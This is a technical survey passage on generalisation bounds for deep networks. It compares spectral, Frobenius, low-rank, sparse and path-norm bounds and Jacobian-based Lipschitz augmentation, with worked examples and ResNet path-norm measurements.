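Limiting only the spectral norms is not enough for a result of this kind, because the same paper's lower bound then has an extra factor of √h. When the Frobenius norms are limited, this factor disappears and the lower bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on the norms. For more than one layer, the lower bound's construction uses an activation function that acts on several neurons jointly, so it does not establish whether the same bound holds for deep ReLU networks.

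### Distance from initialisation

A trained weight matrix is its random initial value plus the change that training made. The initial value does not depend on the training labels, so a class of networks close to one fixed starting point can be small even if the starting weights are large. A bound can therefore use the size of the change instead of the size of the weights. The reference matrices M_i in the spectral bound serve this purpose.

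The gain is greatest for wide networks. A common initialisation scheme draws the weights of a layer of width h with variance 2/h, which gives a Frobenius norm of about √(2h), or 45 at width 1,000 and 141 at width 10,000. The change in the weights during training need not grow with width. Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Size-free generalization bounds for convolutional neural networks*, point to theoretical results in which large networks can reach many well-behaved functions with only a small change in their weights, and this change is expected to shrink as the number of weights increases.

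Peeling does not extend easily to this setting. Its proof for the Frobenius norm rescales the incoming weights of each neuron. This works if the class is centred on zero, but it can move the weights outside a small region around a nonzero starting point. The covering and PAC-Bayes proofs allow a nonzero starting point, but their correction factors can be √h times larger than the Frobenius distance, which cancels much of the benefit in a wide network.

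Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, reduce this dependence on width to a logarithm for networks with one hidden layer. Let w_j be the incoming weights of hidden neuron j, w_j⁰ their initial values and v_j its outgoing weight. For a network with one output and inputs of length 1, the main terms are

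(1/√n) × Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖ + (‖v‖/n) × √(Σ_i Σ_j σ(w_j⁰ · x_i)²).

The first sum is a path norm that uses the distance each neuron's incoming weights moved during training, instead of the weights themselves. The second term measures the hidden layer's outputs at initialisation. The path norm is never larger than the product of ‖v‖ and the Frobenius distance, and can be much smaller. For example, if every outgoing weight is 1/√h and training has moved only one neuron, the path norm is √h times smaller than this product.

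To prove this, Lei and Xie treat the neurons that have hardly moved separately. They group the others by how far they have moved, doubling the maximum distance from one group to the next, and divide the change in each neuron's output by the distance that neuron has moved. Allowing for all the neurons and groups at once adds only a logarithmic factor. The argument works for any Lipschitz activation, and a lower bound for ReLU networks shows that the upper bound on the complexity is tight up to logarithmic factors.

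Lei and Xie also computed the bound with all its constants. They trained networks to tell 1s from 7s on 13,007 MNIST images, and aeroplanes from cars on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The hidden layer had between 64 and 262,144 neurons for MNIST, and up to 131,072 for CIFAR-10. Their bound on the gap stayed below 1 even for the largest network, which had about 268 million weights. None of the earlier bounds they compared it with stayed below 1 in every setting.

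The guarantee covers the network as trained, which is unusual for a figure below 1. But guessing between two equally common classes gives an error of 50%, so a value just below 1 would be of no practical use, even before the training loss is added. The bound still multiplies the two layers' weights together, though neuron by neuron rather than as whole matrices. The theorem does not cover deeper networks, where long products become a problem.

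### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer with one 3 × 3 filter has nine weights. If the filter wraps around the edges of a 32 × 32 image, the layer's full matrix contains each of those weights 1,024 times. The Frobenius norm of the full matrix is therefore 32 times that of the filter, although the repetition adds no freedom to fit the data.

Long and Sedghi count each weight once. Let N be the number of trainable weights, and let D be the distance from initialisation, measured by adding up the spectral norms of the changes to the layers' full matrices. If the initial matrices have spectral norm 1 and γ is at most 1, the complexity term is, up to a constant,

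√((N × (D + ln(1/γ)) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The number of pixels does not appear in the bound. The proof covers the space of weights directly, which requires a limit on the weight Lipschitz constant. If D_i is the size of the change to layer i, the spectral norm of that layer is at most 1 + D_i. The product of these factors is at most e^D, where D is the sum of the D_i, so moving the weights a small distance changes the loss by at most e^D/γ times that distance. The number of points needed to cover an N-dimensional space is proportional to this constant raised to the power N, so its logarithm contains the term N × D, which grows with the sum over layers rather than the product.

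The paper compares the new bound with the spectral bound for a network whose layers start as the identity and whose training adds 1/k² to every entry of each k × k filter. For ten layers, 64 channels, 3 × 3 filters, 32 × 32 images and a margin of 1, the main term of the spectral bound is about 10^23 before dividing by √n and without its logarithm. The main term of the new bound is 15,360, or about 69 after dividing by √n with n = 50,000 examples. The new bound is therefore much smaller but still vacuous. The network has N = 368,640 weights, and any bound that grows with √(N/n) is hard to make useful when the weights outnumber the examples.

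### Low-rank layers

A bound that counts weights can be tightened if many of them are redundant. An h × h matrix of rank r takes only about 2hr numbers to describe, instead of h². Trained weight matrices rarely have exactly low rank, but they often have a few large singular values and many small ones.

Ledent and colleagues handle this by splitting each weight matrix at a threshold. The part with singular values above the threshold has low rank, so they cover it by counting parameters. The part below has a small Frobenius norm, so they cover it with a norm-based argument. The best threshold depends on a number p between 0 and 2, which also sets the tunable power on the product of spectral norms. Let Q_i be the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values of W_i, divided by the p-th power of its spectral norm. With the same p in every layer, inputs of length at most 1 and all layers of width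 h, the main term is, leaving out the factors for the margin, constants and logarithms,

√(L/n) × (s_1 × … × s_L)^(p/(p+2)) × √(Σ_i Q_i^(2/(p+2)) × h^(1 + p/(p+2))),

where s_i is the spectral norm of W_i. At p = 0 that power is zero and Q_i is the rank. Larger values of p discount the small singular values but bring back part of the product. For example, a matrix with ten singular values of 1 and 990 of 0.01 has rank 1,000, but Q is 109 at p = 0.5 and 19.9 at p = 1.

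The next table shows roughly how many examples each bound needs for its complexity term to fall to 1. It uses the earlier rank example, with width 1,000, rank 10, spectral norms of 1, and inputs and margin of size 1. The figure for the spectral bound assumes that the reference matrices are zero and that the rows of each weight matrix have equal length. All figures omit constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Examples needed | 5 layers | 10 layers | Product over layers |
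|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius, by peeling | L × r^L | 500,000 | 10^11 | Frobenius norms |
| Spectral, by covering | L³ × h × r | 1.25 million | 10 million | Spectral norms |
| Counting all weights | L² × h² | 25 million | 100 million | Only in logarithms |
| Low-rank, at p = 0 | L² × h × r | 250,000 | 1 million | Only in logarithms |

The low-rank bound needs the fewest examples at both depths, but even at the smaller depth it needs five times as many as CIFAR-10's training set contains. It also avoids a problem with a competing low-rank bound by Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2025), which keeps the full product of spectral norms and multiplies it by a constant raised to the power L. Ledent and colleagues put that constant at 11 or more, which would give a factor of at least 161,000 for five layers.

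For convolutional layers, the low-rank bound again counts each filter weight once. A layer with 3 × 3 filters and 256 channels in and out has 589,824 weights. If its filter matrix has rank 20, the bound replaces this number with (256 + 2,304) × 20 = 51,200.

This bound depends on the trained matrix itself having low rank, so it usually works best with reference matrices of zero, unlike bounds based on distance from initialisation. A user can compute both kinds of bound and keep the smaller if each holds with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Ledent and colleagues note that most research on low rank in trained networks concerns hidden outputs rather than weights, and that smaller networks do not always have low-rank weights.

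### Sparse connections

Nong and Ledent use the same idea for individual weights, counting the few large ones and covering the many small ones by their norm. Their bound contains the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute weights, with p between 0 and 1. As p approaches zero, this sum becomes the number of non-zero weights, and the bound becomes

√((L/n) × number of non-zero weights) + L/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/n),

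up to constants and logarithms. For p above zero, the product of spectral norms remains. An earlier bound for sparse networks, proved by peeling, contains a factor of k^L, where k is the largest number of active connections entering any neuron.

Neither sparsity nor low rank implies the other. A 1,000 × 1,000 diagonal matrix with no zeros on the diagonal has only 1,000 non-zero entries but full rank. Up to constants, its parameter count is therefore about 1,000 in the sparse bound and about a million in the low-rank bound. For a rank-one matrix of the same size with no zero entries, the two counts are swapped.

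Nong and Ledent tested their bound on CIFAR-10, using networks with three convolutional layers and five fully connected layers of width 400 to 1,000. Ignoring logarithmic terms, both this bound and the low-rank bound were much smaller than one that counts every weight. The training objective included a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, so the result does not show how sparse a network trained without it would be. With eight layers and 50,000 examples, the first term falls below 1 only if fewer than 6,250 weights are non-zero, even without constants and logarithms, while a single fully connected layer of width 1,000 has a million weights.

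### Full-rank weights and Koopman operators

In *Koopman-based generalization bound*, Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues (2023) derive a bound that is smallest when a network's weight matrices have full rank and stretch all directions by similar amounts. Low rank cannot explain why networks with full-rank matrices generalise.

A Koopman operator describes a layer by its effect on functions instead of vectors. For a linear layer W, it turns a function g into the function x ↦ g(Wx). A network is then a chain of these operators applied to a final function, and its norm in a suitable function space is at most the product of the operators' norms. If W is invertible, then by a change of variables the integral of g(Wx)² equals the integral of g² divided by |det W|. A layer that expands volume therefore makes this integral smaller.

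Rademacher complexity depends on the values of a function at particular points, which its integral does not control. The proof therefore uses a space that also measures derivatives, up to an order s greater than half the width. These can grow by a factor of ‖W‖^s, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, so a square layer contributes at most

max(1, ‖W‖^s) / √|det W|.

For an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects its input, this factor is 1 at any width h, while the Frobenius norm is √h. But in a wide layer, small departures from orthogonality can make the factor very large. At width 1,000, s must exceed 500, so if one singular value is 1.1 and the other 999 are 1, the factor is about 10^20. If any singular value is zero, the determinant is zero and this version of the bound is infinite.

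The bound still contains a product over the layers, with a further factor for each activation function. Standard ReLU does not satisfy the assumptions because it sends all negative numbers to zero, so the composed function can be constant over an infinite region and have an infinite integral. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a fraction instead, and smooth, invertible variants of it can satisfy the assumptions.

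### Adapting the noise to the network

PAC-Bayes proofs can also use the structure of a network. Yi and colleagues describe the network's sensitivity to changes in its weights with a matrix A such that adding noise u to the weights changes no output by more than ‖Au‖. They choose the noise to minimise an upper bound on the KL divergence. The covariance of this noise is proportional to (I + cAᵀA)⁻¹, where c is proportional to the sum of the squared weights divided by γ², so directions in which A is large receive less noise.

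The choice of A determines the bound. Besides the case in which only a few directions matter, where the product stays the same, the paper covers four:

- With no special structure, the bound has the product of spectral norms and a correction factor. Under the square root, the published formula has h² where the 2017 PAC-Bayes bound has h ln(Lh), which makes it about 11 times larger for five layers of width 1,000.
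- For residual networks, each factor in the product is the layer's spectral norm plus 1. Fifty layers with a norm of 0.1 give 1.1^50, or about 117.
- For convolutions that wrap around the edges of the image, the factors are the largest Fourier coefficients of the filters.
- For convolutions that do not wrap around, the factors are the sums of the absolute filter weights.

The more favourable forms apply only when the architecture enforces the structure they require. All five forms still contain a product over layers, because A has to bound the effect of a weight change on every possible input, including one that the other layers amplify as much as their norms allow.

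## Adding up paths instead of multiplying layers

A product of layer norms measures each layer separately, so it doesn't reflect whether the large weights in one layer connect to those in the next. The L1 path norm V accounts for these connections. Each path from an input to an output contributes the absolute value of the product of its weights, and V is the sum of these contributions. A bias counts as the weight on a constant input of 1, so paths can start there too.

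### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons A and B, and one output:

f(x) = σ(x_1 − 2x_2) − 4σ(0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2).

| Path | Product of weights | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 → A → output | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| x_2 → A → output | −2 × 1 | 2 |
| x_1 → B → output | 0.5 × −4 | 2 |
| x_2 → B → output | 0.5 × −4 | 2 |

The path norm is 7. The matching layer product multiplies each layer's largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron. These sums are 3 in the first layer and 5 in the last, so the product is 15.

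The product of layer norms can exceed the path norm by any amount. Consider the network f(x) = 0 × σ(Mx) + M × σ(0 × x), where M is large. The first layer's only non-zero weight leads into one hidden neuron, and the output layer's only non-zero weight leads out of the other. Each layer has a spectral norm, a Frobenius norm and a largest weight sum of M, so the product is M² for any of these norms. But every path includes a zero weight, so the path norm and the function are both zero.

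### Rescaling symmetry

The ReLU satisfies σ(λt) = λσ(t) for any λ > 0, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the network's function unchanged. The two factors cancel along every path through the neuron, so the path norm does not change either. The layer product does change, as the next table shows for neuron B in the example.

| λ for neuron B | Layer product | Path norm |
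|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,203 | 7 |
| 1 | 15 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 300 | 304 | 7 |

All four rows describe the same function, but a bound based on the layer product gives a different guarantee for each. Products of spectral or Frobenius norms have the same defect. It arises when neurons within a layer are rescaled by different amounts. Rescaling a whole layer and compensating in the next leaves the product unchanged, because the two changes cancel.

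The smallest layer product in the table equals the path norm, and this is no accident. Let V(v) be the path norm of the part of the network that ends at neuron v, with V = 1 for an input. Every path to v passes through one of the neurons u that feed it, so

V(v) = Σ_u |w_{u→v}| × V(u) ≤ (Σ_u |w_{u→v}|) × (largest V(u)).

Applying this layer by layer shows that the path norm of a network with one output never exceeds the product of the largest weight sums. The two are equal if the absolute weights entering each hidden neuron add up to 1. Rescaling can arrange this for any neuron whose incoming weights are not all zero. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved this equality for layered networks in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015). With several outputs, the comparison holds for each output separately.

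The path norm can still exceed a product of spectral norms. For example, a single layer with d incoming weights of 1/√d has a spectral norm of 1 and a path norm of √d. But path-norm bounds multiply the path norm by the largest input coordinate, which can be much smaller than the input's Euclidean norm.

### The path norm still bounds the Lipschitz constant

Bounds based on the path norm V are not Lipschitz-free, because V is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Wherever the same neurons stay active, a ReLU network is linear, and its slope with respect to an input coordinate is the sum of the products of the weights along the active paths from that coordinate. The absolute slopes therefore add up to at most V, so the output cannot change by more than V times the largest change in any input coordinate.

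The example network is steepest where both hidden neurons are active. Its slopes there are 1 − 2 = −1 for x_1 and −2 − 2 = −4 for x_2, so the Lipschitz constant is 5 if we measure a change in the input by its largest coordinate. The path norm of 7 is larger because it doesn't account for the cancellation between the two paths from x_1.

A limit on the path norm restricts the network more than a limit on its Lipschitz constant alone. Path-norm bounds shrink as 1/√n, whereas Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks*, point out that generic bounds for Lipschitz functions shrink only as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of input values. For ImageNet, d is 150,528 and n is about 1.27 million, so n^(−1/d) is 0.9999.

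### From 2^L to √L

The 2015 bound of Neyshabur and colleagues covers any feed-forward ReLU network with one output, including one whose connections skip layers. If every allowed network has a path norm of at most V and no input coordinate exceeds B in size, then

Rademacher complexity ≤ 2^L × V × B × √(ln(2d)/n).

In *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, Barron and Klusowski (2019) avoid the factor 2^L for layered networks. They first rescale the network so that the absolute weights entering every neuron, including the output, add up to 1, and multiply the inputs by V to keep the function unchanged.

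After this step, each neuron takes a weighted average of the previous layer's outputs, up to signs. An average cannot agree with the random signs better than the best of its members does, so the proof can discard the weights of each layer without paying for their size. Peeling inside an exponential then turns 2^L into L ln 2, and the bound becomes

V × B × √(2(L ln 2 + ln(2d))/n).

For 18 layers and 150,528 input values, the factor multiplying V × B/√n falls from about 930,000 to 7.1. The second theorem of Golowich and colleagues has the same form, with the layer product in place of V.

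### Extending the theorem to modern networks

Most image classifiers also have several outputs, skip connections and pooling layers. The 2023 theorem of Gonon and colleagues covers all of these, as well as biases. Let m be the number of outputs, K the largest number of values that any max-pooling neuron compares, and c the most the loss can change per unit change in the output. If B is at least 1 and V limits the path norm summed over all outputs, then for a network with ordinary max-pooling

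expected generalisation gap ≤ (4B/√n) × c × V × √(L ln(5K) + ln(2.5(d + 1)m)).

The constant c is √2 for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, and 2/γ for the ramp loss. The theorem requires independent examples and max-pooling neurons without biases. It bounds the average gap over random training sets, and a guarantee with probability 1 − δ needs mild extra assumptions on the loss. V is a limit fixed before training, so using the trained network's own path norm requires a grid of possible values, as in the earlier bounds.

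The proof must overcome two obstacles that do not arise for layered networks with separate norm limits. The first is that a limit on V alone lets individual weights be arbitrarily large, because rescaling can offset a large weight with a small one. Gonon and colleagues therefore normalise the network neuron by neuron, so that the absolute weights and bias entering each hidden neuron add up to 1 or 0. This changes neither the function nor the path norm.

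The other obstacle is that a network with skip connections has no clear layers to peel. The proof instead works backwards from each neuron to the neurons that feed it. At every step it separates ReLU, max-pooling and purely linear neurons, which raises the factor per step from 2 to 5. A new inequality handles max-pooling by replacing the largest of K values with the sum of all K, each with its own random sign, which introduces another factor of K. As before, these factors enter the result only through a logarithm, ln(5K).

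If the max-pooling neurons form separate layers and no connection skips over them, the proof needs to count K only at those layers. The 152-layer ResNet meets this condition, and the change reduces its square-root factor from about 24 to 13.

### One forward pass

Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, put the number of paths in an 18-layer ResNet at about 10^53, far too many to list. Fortunately, a single run of the network is enough to add them up:

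1. Replace every weight and bias with its absolute value.
2. Replace every max-pooling neuron with one that adds up its inputs.
3. Feed in an input whose entries are all 1, and add up the outputs.

When no weights are negative, the ReLUs change nothing, and the output is the sum over all paths. In the example, A outputs 1 + 2 = 3 and B outputs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the network outputs 1 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 7.

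The second step matters because max-pooling passes on only one of its inputs. A max-pooling neuron that receives two inputs of 1 returns 1, although two paths run through it and the path norm is 2. Average-pooling over K values needs no such replacement, but each of its connections must count as a weight of 1/K. In 2024, computing the path norm of ResNet-18 took 15 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

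### The ImageNet test

In 2023 Gonon and colleagues computed the bound for ResNets trained on ImageNet. For ResNet-18, the cross-entropy bound is the path norm V multiplied by a factor between 0.08 and 0.12, depending on how the proof treats pooling. The path norm would therefore have to be about 10 for the bound to be near 1, roughly the size of the training loss.

| Network | L1 path norm | L2 path norm | L4 path norm |
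|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 250 | 7.2 × 10^−6 |
| ResNet-34 | overflow | 110 | 4.9 × 10^−6 |
| ResNet-50 | overflow | 2.0 × 10^8 | 6.7 × 10^−4 |
| ResNet-101 | overflow | 2.9 × 10^9 | 3.0 × 10^−4 |
| ResNet-152 | overflow | 8.9 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^−4 |

The L1 path norm of ResNet-18 is about 29 orders of magnitude too large for the bound to be useful. For the deeper networks, the calculation overflowed 32-bit arithmetic, which can hold numbers only up to about 3 × 10^38. Bounding the classification error instead does not help, because the largest margin on the training images is only about 30. The theorem also does not strictly apply to these networks, because they were trained on randomly cropped images rather than the fixed training set, but this is a minor problem compared with a factor of 10^29.

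Even small weights can produce a path norm of 10^30, which over 18 layers corresponds to a factor of about 46 per layer. A neuron in a 3 × 3 convolution with 256 input channels has 2,304 incoming weights, so an average absolute weight of 0.02 gives that factor. In the network itself, positive and negative contributions largely cancel and many neurons are inactive, but the path norm counts every path in full.

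Good accuracy does not require a path norm this large. Gonon and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 in 19 rounds. In each round they removed the smallest 20% of the remaining convolutional weights and 10% of those in the final layer, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained again. The path norm fell to about 10^17. Test accuracy was higher than the full network's for the first 11 rounds, and was still far better than guessing in the last round, when less than 2% of the convolutional weights were left. The bound remains vacuous by 16 orders of magnitude, and the result comes from a single run.

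### Why the small L2 and L4 values do not help

The L2 path norm is the square root of the sum of the squared path products, and the L4 path norm is the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers. Both shrink the contribution of small products. If a million paths each have a product of 0.001, the L1 norm is 1,000, the L2 norm is 1 and the L4 norm is about 0.03.

No theorem justifies substituting these values directly for the L1 norm. With the L4 value for ResNet-18, the cross-entropy bound would limit the generalisation gap to less than one in a million, which is plainly false.

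The problem is that copying neurons enough times can make the L2 path norm tiny, even for a very complicated function. Replacing a hidden neuron with 100 copies, each with a hundredth of the original outgoing weights, leaves the function and the L1 path norm unchanged. But each path through the neuron becomes 100 paths, each with a hundredth of the original product, so their contribution to the L2 norm falls by a factor of 10, and to the L4 norm by a factor of about 32.

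Neyshabur and colleagues proved that for any exponent above 1, limiting the norm does not guarantee generalisation in networks of three or more layers unless something also limits the width. Their general theorem gives a bound with the L2 path norm for layered networks of width h, but it contains the factor (2√h)^(L−1). For 18 layers of width 1,000, that factor is about 4 × 10^30, which cancels the gain from using the L2 norm instead of the L1 norm. A useful L2 bound would have to depend much less on width, and no such bound has appeared.

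### Attempts to close the gap

Besides better use of the L2 norm, Gonon and colleagues suggested several remedies in 2023:

- Train networks to be sparse, or penalise the path norm during training.
- Count only the paths that typical inputs activate, since the proof allows for an input that activates all of them at once.
- Use the fact that convolutional layers repeat the same weights.
- Stop charging for all K inputs of a max-pooling neuron when only one passes through. For ResNets, this could save at most a factor of about 9.

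Neyshabur and colleagues noticed in 2015 that if two later neurons use the same hidden feature, the path norm counts it twice, just as if the network had computed it separately for each. Penalising the path norm therefore does not encourage feature sharing, one of the main attractions of depth. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) develops a theory of training with such a penalty, using a mixture of the L1 and L2 norms, but does not settle whether the penalty can make the bound informative for a large image classifier.

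Another approach counts fewer paths. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and one output has eight paths. It has ten weights, but rescaling its four hidden neurons doesn't change its output, so only six of the eight path products can vary freely. *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm* (2018) builds a norm from such a set of independent paths, because the ordinary path norm tracked the gap poorly in larger networks. However, the bound grows exponentially with depth, and Gonon and colleagues object that it also requires the path products to stay above a minimum size.

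Later work has made more progress on the weight Lipschitz constant. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, compare two settings of the weights, θ and θ′, by their path products. Let Φ(θ) be the list of all path products. The path-metric is the sum of the absolute differences between Φ(θ) and Φ(θ′). If no weight changes sign, then for every input x

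‖f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)‖_1 ≤ max(1, largest |x_i|) × ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖_1.

In the example, deleting the connection from B to the output removes two paths of size 2 each, so the path-metric is 4. The output can therefore change by at most 4 for inputs between −1 and 1, and it changes by exactly 4 at x = (1, 1). An earlier bound, which uses the width, the depth, the layer norms and the largest change in any weight, gives 480.

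The condition on signs is necessary. The networks σ(x) and −σ(−x) have weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each has a single path whose weights multiply to 1, so the path-metric between them is zero even though they are different functions. Pruning never violates the condition and only shrinks weights, so the path-metric between the original and pruned networks is the difference between their path norms, here 7 − 3, and takes two forward passes to compute.

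The path-metric gives a generalisation bound through covering numbers, but Gonon and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is looser than the 2023 one. They used the metric for pruning, removing the weights that contribute least to the path norm. On ResNet-18, this matched the accuracy of removing the smallest weights, and rescaling the neurons beforehand did not change which weights it removed.

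PAC-Bayes bounds have gained more from rescaling symmetry, because rescaling a neuron can also change their KL term. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) proves that the bound still holds if the KL term compares distributions over path products and weight signs instead of over the weights. This new term is hard to compute, but it is never larger than the ordinary KL term after any fixed rescaling. A user can therefore search for the best rescaling after training without invalidating the bound.

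Rouchouse and colleagues give an algorithm that finds this optimum. On fully connected networks for MNIST and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, it typically reduced the KL term by a factor of 4 and the whole bound by a factor of 2, which brought some vacuous bounds below 1. The guarantee covers the average error of randomly drawn weights, not the error of the trained network. Lebeurrier and colleagues instead use path products to choose a rescaling before training. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, this rescaling cut the number of epochs needed to reach the usual accuracy by a factor of 1.5, but their work does not address the size of the bound.

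### Attention layers

The 2023 theorem requires activations for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Gonon and colleagues expect the proof to extend to leaky ReLU, but smooth activations such as SiLU lack this property. Neither the theorem nor the 2024 path-metric bound covers attention.

Attention is a harder case because its output is not a sum of path products times inputs. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so any path norm that bounded this constant would be infinite. Extending path norms to attention would therefore require restricting the inputs or altering the attention layer.

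Recent bounds for transformers use other approaches. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) uses the rank and norms of the weight matrices. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) compares its bounds mainly with two earlier ones that limit the norm of each matrix and use covering numbers. At least one of those earlier bounds still contains factors for how errors grow from layer to layer.

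## Measuring sensitivity on the training data

Layer norms and path norms account for the worst possible input. A trained network is usually far less sensitive at the examples it has to classify, as the measurements on ResNet50 showed. Several bounds therefore use Jacobian norms, which measure how strongly one layer's output responds to a small change in an earlier layer's output at a given example.

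### Noise fades on its way through the network

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, tested the sensitivity of VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They added random noise with 10% of the input's length to the input of one layer, then measured the error relative to the signal at later layers. The relative error fell rapidly from 10%, so these layers amplified the noise less than the signal.

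A single matrix can have this effect. Take a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with one singular value of 3 and 999 of 0.05, and an input of length 1 along the direction the matrix stretches most. The output has length 3. Random noise of length 0.1 spreads over all 1,000 directions, nearly all of which shrink it, so its length falls to about 0.011. The relative error therefore falls from 10% to 0.4%. The spectral norm gives the worst case, in which the noise points along the stretched direction and its length grows to 0.3.

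Training seems to produce this alignment between inputs and weights. In VGG-19, the layers became much more resistant to noise during training, especially from the eighth layer upwards, where most of the weights are.

### Why a measured value cannot replace the constant

Replacing the product of the norms in the spectral bound with the largest Jacobian norm on the training set does not give a valid bound. A function of one variable can fit any labels, including random ones, with zero slope at every training point, by rising or falling steeply between the points. A bound that relied only on the slopes at the training points would wrongly guarantee that this function generalises.

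The proof of the spectral bound also fails, because its Rademacher inequality requires a class of functions that is fixed before the data is drawn. The class of networks whose Jacobian norms are at most 5 on the training examples changes with the training set. A network in this class may also have larger Jacobian norms at new examples.

### Lipschitz augmentation

The remedy is to move the condition from the class of functions into the loss. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple version of this for a network with one hidden layer. The loss is the larger of two ramps, one that rises as the margin shrinks, like the ordinary ramp loss, and one that rises as the hidden layer's output becomes too long. An example counts as a failure if the network misclassifies it or if its hidden output is unusually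 long. The class of networks stays fixed, and the bound contains the measured length of the hidden outputs instead of the first layer's spectral norm.

Wei and Ma (2020), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, extend this idea to deep networks and to Jacobian norms. For each quantity they want to limit, they define a soft indicator. It equals 1 while the quantity is at most κ, falls in a straight line to 0 at 2κ, and stays at 0 after that. The augmented loss is

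1 + (ramp loss − 1) × (product of all the soft indicators).

If every indicator is 1, the augmented loss equals the ordinary ramp loss. If the ramp loss is 0.2 and one indicator drops to 0.5, the augmented loss is 0.6. If any indicator is 0, the augmented loss is 1, whatever the network predicts.

The augmented loss is never smaller than the original, so an upper bound on its expected value also bounds the test error. If each κ is at least the largest value measured on the training set, the two losses are equal on every training example. Proving the bound for a grid of κ values again extends the guarantee to any network that training produces.

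The augmented loss must also be Lipschitz in every hidden layer, with a constant that does not grow exponentially with depth. Wherever a Jacobian norm exceeds 2κ, the loss is flat at 1, so the network's steepness doesn't matter there. But the indicators also change with the hidden layers, and could change very quickly. Wei and Ma first tried limiting only the Jacobians from each hidden layer to the loss, but could not control how fast these Jacobians change, because each is a product of the derivatives of all the later layers.

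They solved the problem by limiting the Jacobian between every pair of layers. The change in a product of three derivatives, from p_1p_2p_3 to q_1q_2q_3, is

(p_1 − q_1)p_2p_3 + q_1(p_2 − q_2)p_3 + q_1q_2(p_3 − q_3).

Each term contains the change in one layer's derivative, multiplied by the Jacobians of the layers on either side. The new indicators limit those Jacobians. The change in the layer's derivative is small if the activation function is smooth, meaning that its derivative has a finite Lipschitz constant. Adding up the terms gives a constant that is a polynomial in the chosen limits.

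The last step adapts the covering argument behind the spectral bound. In an ordinary network, each layer feeds only the next, but in the augmented loss, every hidden layer and every derivative also feeds the output directly. Wei and Ma prove that it is still enough to cover each of these parts separately and add up the logarithms of the covering numbers.

### A bound that is polynomial in depth

Let J be the largest Jacobian norm between any two layers and T the greatest length of any input or hidden output, both measured on the training set and both at least 1. Let b_i be the sum of the lengths of the rows of W_i, and c_i the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For a network that classifies every training example correctly with a margin of at least γ, the simplified theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

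test error ≤ Õ( [(J/γ + L³J²) × T × (1 + Σ_i b_i^(2/3))^(3/2) + L²J × (1 + Σ_i c_i^(2/3))^(3/2)] / √n + L√(ln(1/δ)/n) ).

The guarantee covers the network as trained and contains no product over the layers. This is consistent with the lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues, which applies to classes of networks constrained only by their norms. Individual spectral norms still matter because the Jacobian of a single linear layer is its weight matrix, which makes J at least as large as the largest spectral norm.

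A polynomial can still be very large. The next table uses the worked example for the spectral bound, in which every layer has a spectral norm of 3 and b_i = 90, and assumes J = 10 and T = 3 at every depth. It omits constants, logarithms and the second group of terms, which is smaller at width 1,000.

| Layers | Spectral bound | Simplified augmentation bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 170,000 |
| 10 | 25,000 | 3.8 million |
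| 20 | 4.2 billion | 87 million |

On these assumptions, the new bound is smaller only from 16 layers upwards, and it is vacuous at every depth. This is partly because the version used here is simplified. The full theorem keeps a separate Jacobian norm for each pair of layers instead of using the largest one everywhere, and it allows reference matrices. Wei and Ma also prove a bound for recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly to a sequence. That bound is polynomial in the number of steps if the measured quantities stay small.

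They measured only the leading term of the full theorem's bound. For each hidden layer, they multiplied the length of the layer's output by the norm of the Jacobian from that layer to the network's output, then divided by the margin. They did this for a 16-layer WideResNet, a residual network with extra-wide layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, which rescales hidden values using statistics from a batch of examples. Among the 100 training examples with the largest values, the term was far larger without batch normalisation. This fits the usual finding that batch normalisation improves test accuracy, but one pair of networks cannot show that the lower sensitivity is the cause.

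Wei and Ma also trained WideResNets with 10, 16, 22 and 28 layers. The leading term of their bound was much smaller than the product of the spectral norms divided by the margin, and it grew more slowly with depth. The comparison uses only one network per depth and omits the correction factors of both bounds. The published theorem does not strictly cover residual networks, though they state that a slight modification would extend it to skip connections.

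### ReLU inputs close to zero

The theorem requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, so an arbitrarily small change in a hidden layer can change a Jacobian abruptly. Replacing ReLU with a close smooth approximation does not help much, because the full bound includes the Lipschitz constant of the approximation's derivative, which grows without limit as the approximation improves.

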